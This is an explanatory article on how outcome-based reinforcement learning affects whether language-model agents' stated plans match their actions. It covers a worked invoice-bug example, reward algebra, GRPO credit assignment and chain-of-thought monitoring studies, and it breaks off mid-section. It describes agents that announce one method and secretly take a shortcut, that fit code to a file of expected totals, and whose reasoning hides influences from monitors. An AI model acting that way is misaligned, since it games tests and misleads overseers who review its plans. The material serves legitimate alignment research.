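# Outcome-based reinforcement learning and the gap between AI agents' stated plans and their actions

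## Plans, actions and rewards in language-model agents

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools. A surrounding program, called a scaffold, runs any command the model writes, such as opening a file or running a test, and adds the result to the text from which the model continues. This loop repeats until the agent submits its work or reaches its step limit.

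Many agents write a plan before they act, and users read it to judge what the agent is about to do. How reliable the plan is depends partly on how the model was trained. Developers now train many of these models by rewarding results, such as a correct answer or a program that passes its tests, and a result can be right regardless of the plan. This raises the question of whether such training encourages plans that match actions, and whether rewarding agents for carrying out their plans would help.

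### An agent fixes a bug

In program repair, for example, the agent receives a project's source code and a written bug report, and has to change the code to fix the bug. Scaffolds for this task commonly give the model a ready-made plan. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan et al., 2026) divides this plan into four phases: find the faulty code, reproduce the bug by writing a test that fails on the current code, patch the code, and validate the patch with further tests.

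In one run they describe, the agent combines a scaffold named SWE-agent with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It opens the faulty file, nanops.py, at step 1, then writes and runs a test that reproduces the bug at steps 2 and 3. It edits the file at step 4, spends steps 5 to 7 on a more thorough test, edits again at step 8 to handle corner cases, and reruns the test at step 9 before submitting. In another run, the agent reads code for three steps, patches it at the fourth and submits without reproducing the bug or validating the patch, which does not fix the bug. The full record of an attempt, including its plan, reasoning, commands and output, is called a trajectory.

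Between commands, the model also writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Asked for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm, a model writes that it needs the third side, gets 13 cm from Pythagoras' theorem, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. Working through intermediate steps like this often improves the answer.

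An agent's plan is often a passage in its chain of thought that makes claims about the near future, and these claims can be checked afterwards. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) separates three records from a coding session: the stated plan, the log of executed commands, and the agent's closing report. The agent writes the plan and the report, but the scaffold records the log as the commands run, so the log can be used to check both.

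### Rewards for results and rewards for steps

*SWE-Universe* (2026) builds training tasks from real software. When the agent submits a patch during training, a script runs tests on the changed code, and the pass or fail result is the reward.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2026) describes the model as a policy, a rule that gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers have the model attempt a task several times, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make the higher-scoring ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate example texts, word by word.

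An outcome reward is a score that depends only on how the attempt ended, so two patches that pass the same tests earn the same reward even if their trajectories differed. A process reward depends on the steps the agent took or wrote along the way. It might give credit for reproducing the bug before patching it, even if the patch later fails. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) applies process rewards to coding agents, using a rubric to score them. Training on outcome rewards is outcome-based reinforcement learning. Researchers also call it reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) when a program can verify the answer.

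Outcome rewards became common largely because they are easy to compute. Human judgement does not scale, as Srivastava and Aggarwal note, whereas a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known one or run a test suite thousands of times. Once a task has a working test, scoring another attempt takes only computing time. The supply of such tasks has grown quickly. *SWE-TRACE* describes open collections of executable tasks for coding agents growing from 2,438 tasks in an early collection to 50,000 in a later one, and *GLM-5* (2026) reports that the model's developers built more than 10,000 verifiable environments in nine programming languages. Training on outcome rewards also improves performance, at least as measured by tests. In *SWE-Universe*, reinforcement learning on pass or fail raised the score of a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, from about 32% to a peak of 42% on a benchmark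 of repair tasks in several languages.

Building a good test still takes work, because a test may require something the request never mentioned or pass a patch that does not do what the user asked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated judges that compare the test with the request to look for both faults before a task enters training. The judges do not consider the agent's plan in this comparison.

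A process reward also requires someone to define a good step, which is difficult in program repair. Liu and colleagues found cases in which a model told to reproduce the bug before fixing it wrote an incorrect test and then got stuck trying to satisfy it. With no plan in its instructions, the same model skipped that phase and produced a correct patch. They suspect that in some of these cases the model may have seen the solution in its training data. A reward for following the usual phases would have favoured the failed attempts.

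### Where a reader can object

People read plans because a plan is the last point at which they can change course with little effort, by editing a document. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson on the company's coding agent, tells engineers to ask for a plan that lists the files to change, the order of the work and the tests that will show the change works. The engineer then questions and corrects the plan until a colleague who never saw the conversation could implement the change from the plan alone.

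The software partly supports this. According to Anthropic's documentation, an agent in plan mode can read files and explore but cannot make edits until the user approves the plan. The exception is interactive terminal sessions where the user has made a mode that bypasses permissions available. When approving the plan, the user can choose to review each edit or let the agent proceed without asking. Anthropic's lesson describes a move towards longer unsupervised sessions in which people review documents afterwards. A person who works that way may see nothing between the plan and the finished change. A checking program can also read the plan and stop the agent before it acts.

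The value of such a check depends on three assumptions that are easy to confuse. The agent has to do what the plan lists. Removing a step from the plan has to change what the agent does. The plan also has to include whatever actually drives the agent's behavior, because readers can't object to something the plan leaves out.

### Three senses of a faithful plan

These assumptions correspond to three properties. A plan has adherence when the agent's actions carry it out as written. It has causal use when changing its text changes the agent's actions. It has disclosure when its text mentions what determined those actions. A faithful plan has all three properties, but a plan can lack any one of them and still have the other two.

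Suppose that customers of an online shop complain of invoices one cent too high. The agent writes a plan to inspect the rounding function, write a test that reproduces a wrong total, correct the rounding, and run the project's full test suite. It adds that it has few steps left before its limit. It completes the first three steps but, because of the limit, submits without running the suite. The agent has not adhered to its plan, but the plan did guide its work, since a plan that named the tax function would have led it to edit that function instead. The agent also mentioned the limit that cut its work short.

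In another case, the agent completes every step, and the plan gives its reasons: the complaint is about differences of single cents, and these are the usual steps for such bugs. Both reasons are true, and both shaped what the agent did. But when an experimenter swaps in a plan that puts the fix before the test, the agent still writes the test first, out of a habit it learned in training. Causal use fails here because the plan describes the agent's actions accurately but doesn't influence them, so a reviewer who reordered its steps would have wasted the effort.

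In one example of a failure of disclosure, an agent finds a file that lists the expected totals for a few invoices, and rounding down happens to reproduce all of them. The agent's plan proposes rounding down as normal accounting practice and never mentions the file. The agent carries out each step, and would have rounded to the nearest cent if someone had changed the plan to say so. The plan omits only the real reason for rounding down, which a reviewer most needs to know because a rule chosen to fit a few listed invoices may be wrong for the rest.

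Barez and colleagues draw some of the same distinctions for chain of thought under other names. They require that the reasoning steps be causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its negation should change the answer, and that the conclusion depend on those steps. Together these conditions amount to causal use. Their completeness condition, that the text give all the critical causes of the conclusion, is close to disclosure and does not require a transcript of every internal computation. They also list soundness, or correct reasoning, but treat it as a less strict requirement, since a model can reason badly and report that reasoning truthfully. They do not list adherence, presumably because answering a question about a triangle leaves nothing to carry out.

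A single score for "faithfulness" can mislead because an agent's reasoning can have some of the properties it covers without the others. *C2-Faith* (2026), a test of how well language models judge the reasoning of other models, includes a rating for coverage, meaning whether the text contains all the reasoning needed for the output. The judge must not lower this rating if the text contradicts the final answer. An agent could therefore get full marks for coverage and then do something other than what it had planned.

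The properties also call for different evidence. Measuring adherence only requires comparing the plan with the log, though the comparison involves choices. Liu and colleagues split it into whether every phase occurred, whether the phases came in order, and whether the agent added others. Testing causal use requires an experiment, because an agent might have taken the same steps without the plan. When Liu and colleagues removed the plan from the instructions, most runs of one coding model, Devstral-small, still went through the standard phases, with some other phases in between. High adherence in that model is therefore weak evidence that the plan caused its behavior.

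Disclosure is the hardest to test because the experimenter must know what really determined the action. Experimenters usually solve this by planting the cause, for example by adding a misleading hint to a question. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes the typical result, in which the answer changes to match the hint but the chain of thought stays almost the same and never acknowledges the hint. Disclosure fails in this case, and so does causal use, because the hint influenced the answer without passing through the written reasoning.

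### Given plans, revised plans and broken plans

The scaffold's developers wrote the four-phase repair plan, and Liu and colleagues stress that nothing in the program forces the model to follow it. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* describes a more elaborate version, a design document that a coding agent can follow to deliver a whole feature. In other systems the model writes the plan itself. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) study such plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They treat adherence and plan quality separately, because an agent can follow a poor plan exactly. They add that whether the agent succeeds in the end cannot show which of the two went wrong.

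What it means for an agent to ignore a plan depends on who wrote the plan. An agent that ignores a plan from its instructions has disobeyed, whereas an agent that ignores its own plan has misinformed its reader about what it would do. A plan written by someone else also cannot reveal what drives the agent, so the relevant questions about such a plan are whether the agent follows it and whether the plan affects its actions. Plan mode falls in between, because the agent drafts the plan and the engineer amends and approves it.

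Which text counts as the plan can be unclear, because some agents keep a structured task list and also announce their next moves in prose. In 535 sessions that contained both, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found little overlap between them, with an average score of 0.275 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The task lists tended to come early and follow the user's request, while the prose came later, after the agent had read some code, and covered the next few steps.

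Plans also change for good reasons. The agent may open the rounding function, find it correct, and discover that the extra cent comes from the currency conversion. Changing the rounding anyway would follow the plan without fixing the bug. If the agent writes down the new plan before acting on it, it has revised its plan, and the person or program checking it can object again. An agent that edits the conversion code while its plan still names the rounding function has departed from its plan, even if the edit is right.

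Some tools make it easy for agents to revise their plans openly. According to OpenAI, the coding agent Codex has an `update_plan` command that takes a new plan and an optional explanation. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes a way to judge such changes, in which an evaluator looks for the error or observation that preceded the new plan, asks whether it justified a change, and then assesses whether the new steps address it.

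Even when an agent revises its plan openly, little of what the reader approved may remain. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) collects earlier measurements of agents that repair a plan, changing only what has failed, and agents that write a new one. In one comparison, repair changed 8.9% of the original first-step actions and replanning changed 66%. For travel itineraries, repair kept 86–92% of the content and replanning kept 57–65%. Because a heavily replanned version shares so little with the original, a careful reader has to review it from the start.

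In its lesson, Anthropic tells engineers to update the committed plan in the same commit (the same saved set of changes) whenever the implementation departs from it. This keeps the record accurate for reviewers, who can still refuse to merge the change. But they have lost the chance to object before the agent acted, which is a small loss if the agent edited code but a serious one if it deleted a database.

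## Why a reward for results says nothing about the plan

An agent writes its plan before it acts, so its behaviour on a task comes down to two probabilities: how likely the model is to write a given plan, and how likely it is to take a given action once that plan is part of its text. Multiplying them gives the probability of seeing the two together:

P(plan, action | task) = P(plan | task) × P(action | task, plan)

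The vertical bar means "given", and "action" stands for everything the agent does until it submits. The formula applies to any model that writes its text in order, whether or not its plans are good.

Now add an outcome reward R, which depends on the action and not on the plan. The average reward is the sum, over every pair of plan and action, of the pair's probability times R(action). Since R is the same for every plan that leads to the same action, the sum over plans can come first:

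P(action | task) = sum over plans of P(plan | task) × P(action | task, plan)

average reward = sum over actions of R(action) × P(action | task)

The reward depends only on the total in the first line, which is how often the agent takes each action, whatever plan led to it. Two agents with the same totals earn the same average reward, however differently they plan. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) uses the same sum for question answering, with the chain of thought in place of the plan and the answer in place of the action.

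This result holds only if the scorer has no access to the plan. If a judge read the plan along with the patch, or if the scaffold blocked edits to files the plan had not listed, R would also depend on the plan.

### Swapping the plans

An agent trying to fix the one-cent invoice error could change the rounding function or the currency conversion. Suppose one agent announces the rounding fix in half of its attempts and the conversion fix in the other half, and always makes the fix it announces. A second agent also announces each fix half of the time, but always makes the other one. Both agents make each fix equally often, so they earn the same average reward whatever the two fixes score in the tests, even though the second agent's stated plan is wrong every time.

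Many other agents earn the same reward. Let q be the probability that an agent edits the function its plan names, with each plan still coming up half the time. The agent edits the rounding function with probability ½q + ½(1 − q), which is ½ for every value of q. At q = 1, adherence is perfect and causal use is full. At q = ½, the plan has no effect on which function the agent edits, so there is no causal use. At q = 0, adherence is zero, but causal use is full again because changing the plan reliably changes the edit.

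*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) analyses the same symmetry in a two-player game. An instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends one of two messages, "push red" or "push blue". An executor sees only the message and presses a button. The players' reward depends only on whether the button is the right one for the shape, not on the message. Two strategies earn the maximum reward. In one, the messages have their ordinary English meanings. In the other, the meanings are swapped, so the instructor sends "push red" when the shape calls for blue, and the executor presses blue.

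Which strategy the players learn depends on where they start. Suppose the executor presses the button named in the message 60% of the time, but the instructor names the right button only 30% of the time. They succeed in 46% of rounds (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4). Because the instructor is usually wrong, the executor does better by pressing the other button. Once it does so more than half the time, the instructor does better by naming the wrong button. By the end of training, they succeed in every round, with the instructor always naming the wrong button and the executor always pressing the other one. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the two starting probabilities add up to less than one.

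In a single agent, training reinforces a plan when the actions that follow it succeed, because the plan is part of the rewarded attempt. (GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, compares several attempts at the same task and makes the whole text of each more or less likely.) Suppose that only the conversion fix passes the tests for the agent with the swapped pairs. Attempts that announce the rounding fix succeed, because the agent then edits the conversion. Training therefore makes the false announcement more common, until the agent announces a rounding fix nearly every time and then repairs the conversion. The plan now helps prompt the right action even though it describes that action incorrectly.

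In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) compare the chain of thought to a model's activations, the numbers a network computes internally on the way to its output, because outcome-based training supervises neither directly and shapes both by what they contribute to a rewarded answer. Sullivan and Koller cite an earlier study in which reasoning models wrote passages that no human could understand, but performed considerably worse when those passages were removed.

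### Four agents and a shortcut

The swapped agents earn the same reward as the faithful one, but when a shortcut is available, the intended method may earn less. Suppose the intended method for the invoice bug is to trace the cause and correct it, and the shortcut is to open the file of expected totals and adjust the code until it reproduces them. Consider four agents, each of which always behaves the same way.

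| Agent | Plan | Action | Success rate | Average reward if announcing the shortcut costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Trace the cause and correct it | Intended method | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | Trace the cause and correct it | Shortcut | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | Match the totals in the file | Shortcut | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| D | "Look into the totals and fix them" | Shortcut | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Training on pass or fail moves a model away from A and towards B, C and D, but doesn't favour any of those three over the others. A reviewer would strongly prefer C, because its plan has both adherence and disclosure, so the reviewer can read it and say no. B's plan has neither, and is word for word the plan that A writes. D's plan is so vague that almost no action could contradict it, so it passes a check for adherence, but the reviewer learns nothing from it.

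The last column adds a small penalty for announcing the shortcut, such as a filter might apply to any plan that mentions the file. Only C's reward falls, since B and D never mention the file, and if the penalty exceeds 0.4, C scores below even A. The penalty is meant to discourage the shortcut, but the shortcut still earns as much reward as before for any agent that doesn't mention it in its plan.

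The success rates are invented, but shortcuts do earn reward under this kind of scoring. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, checked whether models had solved hard science and mathematics problems by searching, enumerating or guessing where the problem called for a derivation. One task was to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. The model took the sixth root to estimate their size, then tried nearby numbers until a sequence matched. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct came from such shortcuts. These are probably underestimates, because the automatic judge caught only about 61% of the cases that human experts had identified.

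Ren and colleagues then told the models to avoid such shortcuts and to abstain if they had no valid derivation. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of answers that were both correct and properly derived fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. A little over half of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts. The models were given this instruction at test time and were not trained on it, but accuracy is the same scoring rule that outcome-based reinforcement learning uses. One of the audited models was also a fair example of C, writing "I will bet on a small solution I missed" before it proposed a candidate and checked it.

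### What can still move the text

B, C and D earn the same reward, so the reward does not push a model toward either B or C. Even if nothing in the reward keeps plans true, it does not follow that the reward makes them false.

Sullivan and Koller prove that a model's chain of thought can drift arbitrarily far from human language during training without its expected reward ever falling. Supervised fine-tuning limits this drift because its example texts stay the same. The theorems show what is possible under outcome rewards, but a real training run may produce far less drift.

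They also prove that limiting this drift limits the reward a model can reach. This result is less alarming than it sounds, because their measure of drift grows whenever a model stops giving probability to things people would write, including wrong answers. A model that always answered correctly in plain English would count as having drifted without limit. They acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that human-like reasoning leads to wrong answers on problems people cannot solve, so a model that reasoned like a person and still answered correctly would have changed what the words meant. But a model could also write new, correct reasoning in ordinary words, which a reader could follow even though their measure would count it as drift.

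Chance can change the text even when the reward does not. Developers train on a limited number of attempts, and if B's attempts happen to pass more often than C's in an early batch, B turns up more often in the next one. Reinforcement also tends to favour whichever successful plan the model already writes most often, because that plan is rewarded most often. Theorists of signalling games, such as the game with the two buttons, have long treated this as the way arbitrary signals acquire meaning. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (2023) attributes to Skyrms the idea that meaning emerges when the players settle on one of several equally good systems.

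Sullivan and Koller found something similar in language models. Training runs that began from the same model and used the same data developed different ways of writing. When the tasks called for reasoning the starting model could not already produce, outcome-based training also changed the models' language more than supervised fine-tuning did. Odd wording is a different fault from a false plan, though. An agent could follow an oddly worded plan exactly, and B's false plan is in ordinary English.

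Penalties on length push more definitely towards D. *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a length-aware penalty in DAPO, a widely used training recipe, for attempts that run past the length limit. Other developers go further and reward brevity itself. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with such a reward cut the average length of its responses to mathematics problems from 779 tokens (words or word fragments) to 560, while average accuracy fell only from 54.0% to 53.3%. Training like this is most likely to remove the sentences that add least to the chance of success. An agent's explanation of why it chose a method may well be among them, because the tests pass without it, even though it matters to the reviewer.

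When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, it may stop writing it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that a model trained with rewards for the answer and for the format of the response sometimes left the reasoning section empty and went straight to its answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, the model sometimes earned it by adding more empty sections.

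Penalties on what the model writes can push towards B as well as D, and developers may apply them without meaning to. The obvious case is direct supervision, such as a score that marks down offensive or worrying content in the chain of thought. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues also describe indirect routes. Training the final answer to look good can change the chain of thought too, because the same network weights usually produce both. People who rate answers may see the reasoning and mark the answer down for it, and the next model is then trained on those ratings. Developers who read the chain of thought to find faulty training tasks will repair the faults that agents announce. They will fix C's shortcut but leave B's in the training set, so after several training runs the remaining shortcuts are the ones that no agent mentioned, even though no score was applied to the text.

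### What holds plans to actions

Before outcome-based training begins, a model has already learned from a vast amount of human text. In that text, people who say they will open a file mostly do, so a model's own announcement makes the matching action more likely from the start. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues call the tendency to use words as people do a natural language prior, and think it explains why current chains of thought are mostly readable. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* that how much of this prior survives training depends partly on how good the starting model's reasoning was, and that a small amount of supervised fine-tuning beforehand also helped.

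Using the same words in many tasks also protects their meaning. When Jacob and colleagues trained one executor with two instructors, whose tasks paired the shapes and buttons in opposite ways, the meanings no longer flipped. An instructor that starts by naming the wrong button pushes the executor towards reversing the words' meanings in one task and keeping them in the other. These effects cancel at the start, so the executor's slight initial lean towards English determines which meanings it learns. The proof covers players with a single adjustable number each, but training neural networks on several variants of a strategy game at once also reduced drift. A coding agent uses the word "rounding" in thousands of tasks, so reversing the word's meaning would be hard to learn. The result offers less protection against B, which uses its words in their usual sense but does something else.

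Developers can also hold the model near its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the reward that grows with the distance between the two. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show where training with this penalty ends up if it reaches its optimum:

final probability of a text ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

Here ∝ means "proportional to" and β sets the strength of the penalty. If two texts earn the same reward, the second factor is the same for both, so their odds relative to each other stay the same as at the start.

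Suppose a model behaves like A in 70% of attempts, like C in 20%, like D in 8% and like B in 2%, which is a plausible start for a model that has learned to follow its stated plans. With β = 0.2 and the success rates as rewards, training ends with A at 24%, C at 51%, D at 20% and B at 5%. The shortcut now appears in 76% of attempts, up from 30%, but C is still ten times as common as B, so most of the cheating is stated in the plan. Applying the penalty of 0.1 from the table to C lowers its share to 38%, about six times that of B. In the objective, only the penalty for distance preserves the odds between equally rewarded texts.

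It is unclear how many current models have this protection. *DAPO* (2025) omits the penalty on the grounds that long reasoning takes a model far from its starting point anyway, and in the *Self-Aligned Reward* experiments, removing it made little difference to accuracy. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, training easily collapsed without the penalty, but a β as small as 0.0001 prevented this. A penalty that weak does little to correct random drift in the text. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference model with a recent version of the model in training, so the penalty then protects whatever habits the model has at that point.

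The penalty also needs to cover the plan and the action together. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), programs that had to communicate to translate drifted away from normal language when they were trained only on success. Rewarding natural-sounding messages reduced the drift somewhat but did not preserve their meaning. Tying the messages to images worked best. A reward for natural language would not correct B, whose plan already sounds natural.

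### When the task needs the text

The strongest reason to expect plans to stay informative is that some tasks are too hard to do without writing. A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, can do only a limited number of sequential steps before producing its next token. Longer computations have to use the text as working memory. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues distinguish this necessity to think out loud from a mere propensity to do so, which training could remove without lowering the reward.

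Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, show this with a puzzle. The model receives the links of two chains in arbitrary order, together with a starting point, and must name the last point of the chain that contains it. They prove, under standard assumptions of complexity theory, that a transformer of fixed depth cannot always do this in one step. The reward depends only on the final point, so it does not determine the route. They construct a model that moves back and forth along the chain for an arbitrarily long time and still scores close to the maximum. But training led to the direct route, one point after another. In a related test, a real language model solved chained equations, and another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the expected step-by-step procedure.

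So solutions that earn equal reward are not necessarily equally likely to emerge from training. Training needed some help to reach this one, since the proof assumes a model that already has a slight tendency to follow the chain forwards, and the training tasks had to include easy ones. In the equation experiments, a model trained only on the hardest problems later solved 52.9% of such problems, compared with 96.2% for a model trained on a mixture of difficulties.

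For larger models, the evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR gave models mathematics problems they could not solve unaided, along with a clue to the answer, so that a right answer meant the model had used the clue. Some clues were so hard to decode that the models could not use them without writing out their reasoning. In 21,272 attempts with these clues, METR found three in which the written reasoning plausibly hid what the model had done.

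That count uses a lenient standard. A chain of thought passed if it mentioned the clue or showed the main steps of decoding it. METR gives a made-up example that would pass, in which a model works through the clue's arithmetic correctly but writes that it saw the sum in a dream. When METR required the text to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even with complex clues. The models needed to write out the steps to decode the clue, but that did not make them disclose where the steps came from.

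Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They dispute a 2025 argument by Emmons and colleagues that models fail to disclose an influence when they have already settled on an answer and rationalise it afterwards, so people can monitor any chain of thought the model needs. They asked models to make difficult medical diagnoses, and kept the cases where a model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning first. They then removed one fact about the patient, such as sex, and counted how often the model still reached that diagnosis. If it does so in 50% of attempts with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. By this measure, sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers and a clinical attribute at least 24%. The models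 almost never mentioned either as an influence.

Their explanation is that a task can require writing without requiring the model to write about the factor that matters. For instance, the model may need the text to convert laboratory values into familiar units, but then take in the patient's age in a single step. They expect the text to be reliable only when the factor itself needs many consecutive steps and no training pressure acts on the text. The same would apply to the invoice bug. An agent may have to write a good deal to work out how the totals pass through the code, so its plan will probably show that work, but it can notice that a file lists the expected totals without writing anything.

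## How one score is spread over plan and action

The equal-reward argument concerns averages over every attempt an agent could make. In practice, training uses a few attempts at a time, and each attempt's single score changes the probability of every word the agent wrote in it. These updates can reinforce a false plan or discourage a sound one.

### From one score to every token

GRPO first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on an open model for mathematics. PPO, an older algorithm, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate at each token how well the attempt is going. GRPO saves that cost by using the other attempts at the same prompt as the yardstick:

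advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose an agent makes four attempts at the invoice bug and only the first passes the tests, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The passing attempt's advantage is 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failing attempt's is −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. These figures use the population standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which is 0.5 here and gives advantages of +1.5 and −0.5.

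The rarer result always gets the larger advantage, positive or negative. If three of the four attempts pass, each passing attempt gets +0.58 and the failed one gets −1.73, so a failure is penalized most on tasks the agent has nearly mastered. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero, and *RePO* (2025) points out that the group provides almost nothing to learn from.

GRPO then adjusts the model's weights to make each token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Taking logarithms turns the earlier formula for a plan and an action into a sum:

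log P(plan, action | task) = log P(plan | task) + log P(action | task, plan)

The same advantage multiplies the plan term and the action term. GRPO also limits how far an update can move any one probability, and that limit applies the same way to plan and action.

Now suppose the winner behaved like agent B, stating the intended method and then taking the shortcut. Both terms get +1.73. The first makes that plan more common, and the second makes the shortcut more likely after it, so adherence falls.

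In a failed attempt, the agent may write the same plan, trace the cause correctly, and then edit the wrong line. The plan and action terms both get −0.58. The update rightly makes the wrong edit less likely, although it doesn't indicate which edit would have been correct, and the lost probability spreads over all the alternatives. But it also makes the agent less likely to write a sound plan.

Some of this is noise that more attempts would remove. On average, training makes a plan more or less likely according to how well the attempts that start with it score, so it favors a sound plan that the agent usually carries out well. But if the agent usually makes mistakes in carrying out the sound plan, that plan scores lower than a shortcut, as agent A's did. Training then discourages the sound plan however many attempts there are, and the agent gets less and less practice at carrying it out.

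### The credit-assignment problem

The credit-assignment problem is the difficulty of working out which parts of an attempt led to its score. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the subject, defines a step's credit as the average reward after that step minus the average reward after a substitute step taken from the same restored state. To find a plan's credit, one would return the agent to the moment before it wrote the plan, give it a different plan, and let it continue.

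GRPO instead compares whole attempts, which may differ in every respect. Zhang calls the shared advantage a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter attempts. Agents' attempts are often long. In one software-repair setup, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A wrong command at the third turn gets the same penalty as dozens of correct commands after it.

Logs alone can't always determine how much credit an action deserves. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which one can picture as an agent that restarts a test server whenever it is down and leaves it alone whenever it is up. The server is down half the time, the logs never record its state, and every attempt succeeds. The logs would look the same if restarting always works and leaving the server alone fails when it is down, or if leaving it alone always works and restarting breaks a running server. The credit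 for restarting is +½ in the first case and −½ in the second.

Measurements suggest that GRPO often misplaces credit. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) cut off attempts at mathematics problems after 90% of the reasoning and had the model finish each one again. For short, correct attempts at hard problems, the average share of new endings that were correct was as low as 74%, so some of the original answers were lucky. Many failed attempts cut at the same point reached correct answers when the model finished them again. In *FAPO* (2025), the share of attempts that reached a correct answer through reasoning that another model judged flawed stayed near 30% throughout training, even as accuracy rose.

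Qian and colleagues replaced each attempt's reward with the average score of eight new endings, each continuing from the first part of its reasoning. A 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA model trained this way scored 95.4% on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 91.5% with ordinary GRPO. A Qwen model gained only one point on the same exam. The researchers picked the best version of each model by its exam scores, which inflates all of the results. The method would be harder to apply to plans, because many plans come in the first quarter of the reasoning. When the researchers kept a quarter or less, training made the model worse, because the average then mostly reflected how hard the problem was.

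Early steps also seem more likely to be wrongly penalised in search agents, which answer questions by sending queries to a search engine. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, counted a penalised step as probably correct if every document it retrieved also appeared in a successful attempt at the same question. By this measure, 44% of the penalised intermediate steps of one 7B model were probably correct, and the mistake was more common in earlier rounds. They reduce a step's penalty by the share of its documents that appeared in a successful attempt, so if two of three did, a penalty of −0.58 becomes −0.19.

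Scoring each step separately doesn't remove the problem. *AdaStep* (2026) describes two shopping attempts in which the agent correctly clicked the same product option. One finished in 8 steps, while the other visited more pages and finished in 23. An existing step-level method gave the click an advantage of +3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one because of the steps that followed.

Another approach gives the reasoning less weight in the update. Actions made up about 4% of the tokens a 3B model wrote in a box-pushing puzzle, so under equal weighting the reasoning takes most of the update. In *Resolving Action Bottleneck*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut the weight on reasoning tokens and raised it on the actions the model was least sure of, and success on the puzzle with PPO rose from 26.2% to 37.5%. This would reduce the blame a plan receives for a failure, whether or not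 the plan was at fault.

### Protecting the plan and repairing the action

To treat good and bad plans differently, training needs a way to tell them apart. *PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate phones and computers from screenshots. At each step the agent writes some reasoning and then issues one action, such as a tap at given coordinates. In the paper, "plan" means the words in the reasoning that state the next action. In one example, the agent writes that it will tap the + button in the Pinterest app, but then issues a command to launch the app.

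In *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had already found that phone agents often made such slips. In 14 of 18 combinations of model and test set, the agent's reasoning pointed to the right action more often than the agent took it. The gap was smaller in larger models, but models with 72 billion parameters still reasoned their way to the right action and then took a wrong one in more than 10% of steps.

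Cai and colleagues ask three yes-or-no questions about each step: whether the plan is correct for the task (T), whether the action is valid (A), and whether the action implements the stated plan (C), which is adherence for a single step. T and A determine what training should do.

| Plan correct (T) | Action correct (A) | Treatment in training |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Ordinary GRPO |
| Yes | No | Protect the plan and repair the action, if the two disagree |
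| No | Yes | Ordinary GRPO, with no pressure to follow the wrong plan |
| No | No | Ordinary GRPO, with no credit for agreeing on an error |

They add no reward for agreement between plan and action, because an agent could earn it by changing its plan to match a wrong action. *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026) does add such a reward.

A program selects attempts with T = 1, A = 0 and C = 0 for special treatment during training. It checks T and A against a reference action supplied with each training example. To find the plan, it searches backwards through the last four sentences of the reasoning for an explicit next action, and it rejects plans that are negated or combine several steps. A plan to tap something must give coordinates whose distance from the reference point is within 7% of the screen's shorter side. If the program can't evaluate a plan, the attempt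 stays in ordinary GRPO.

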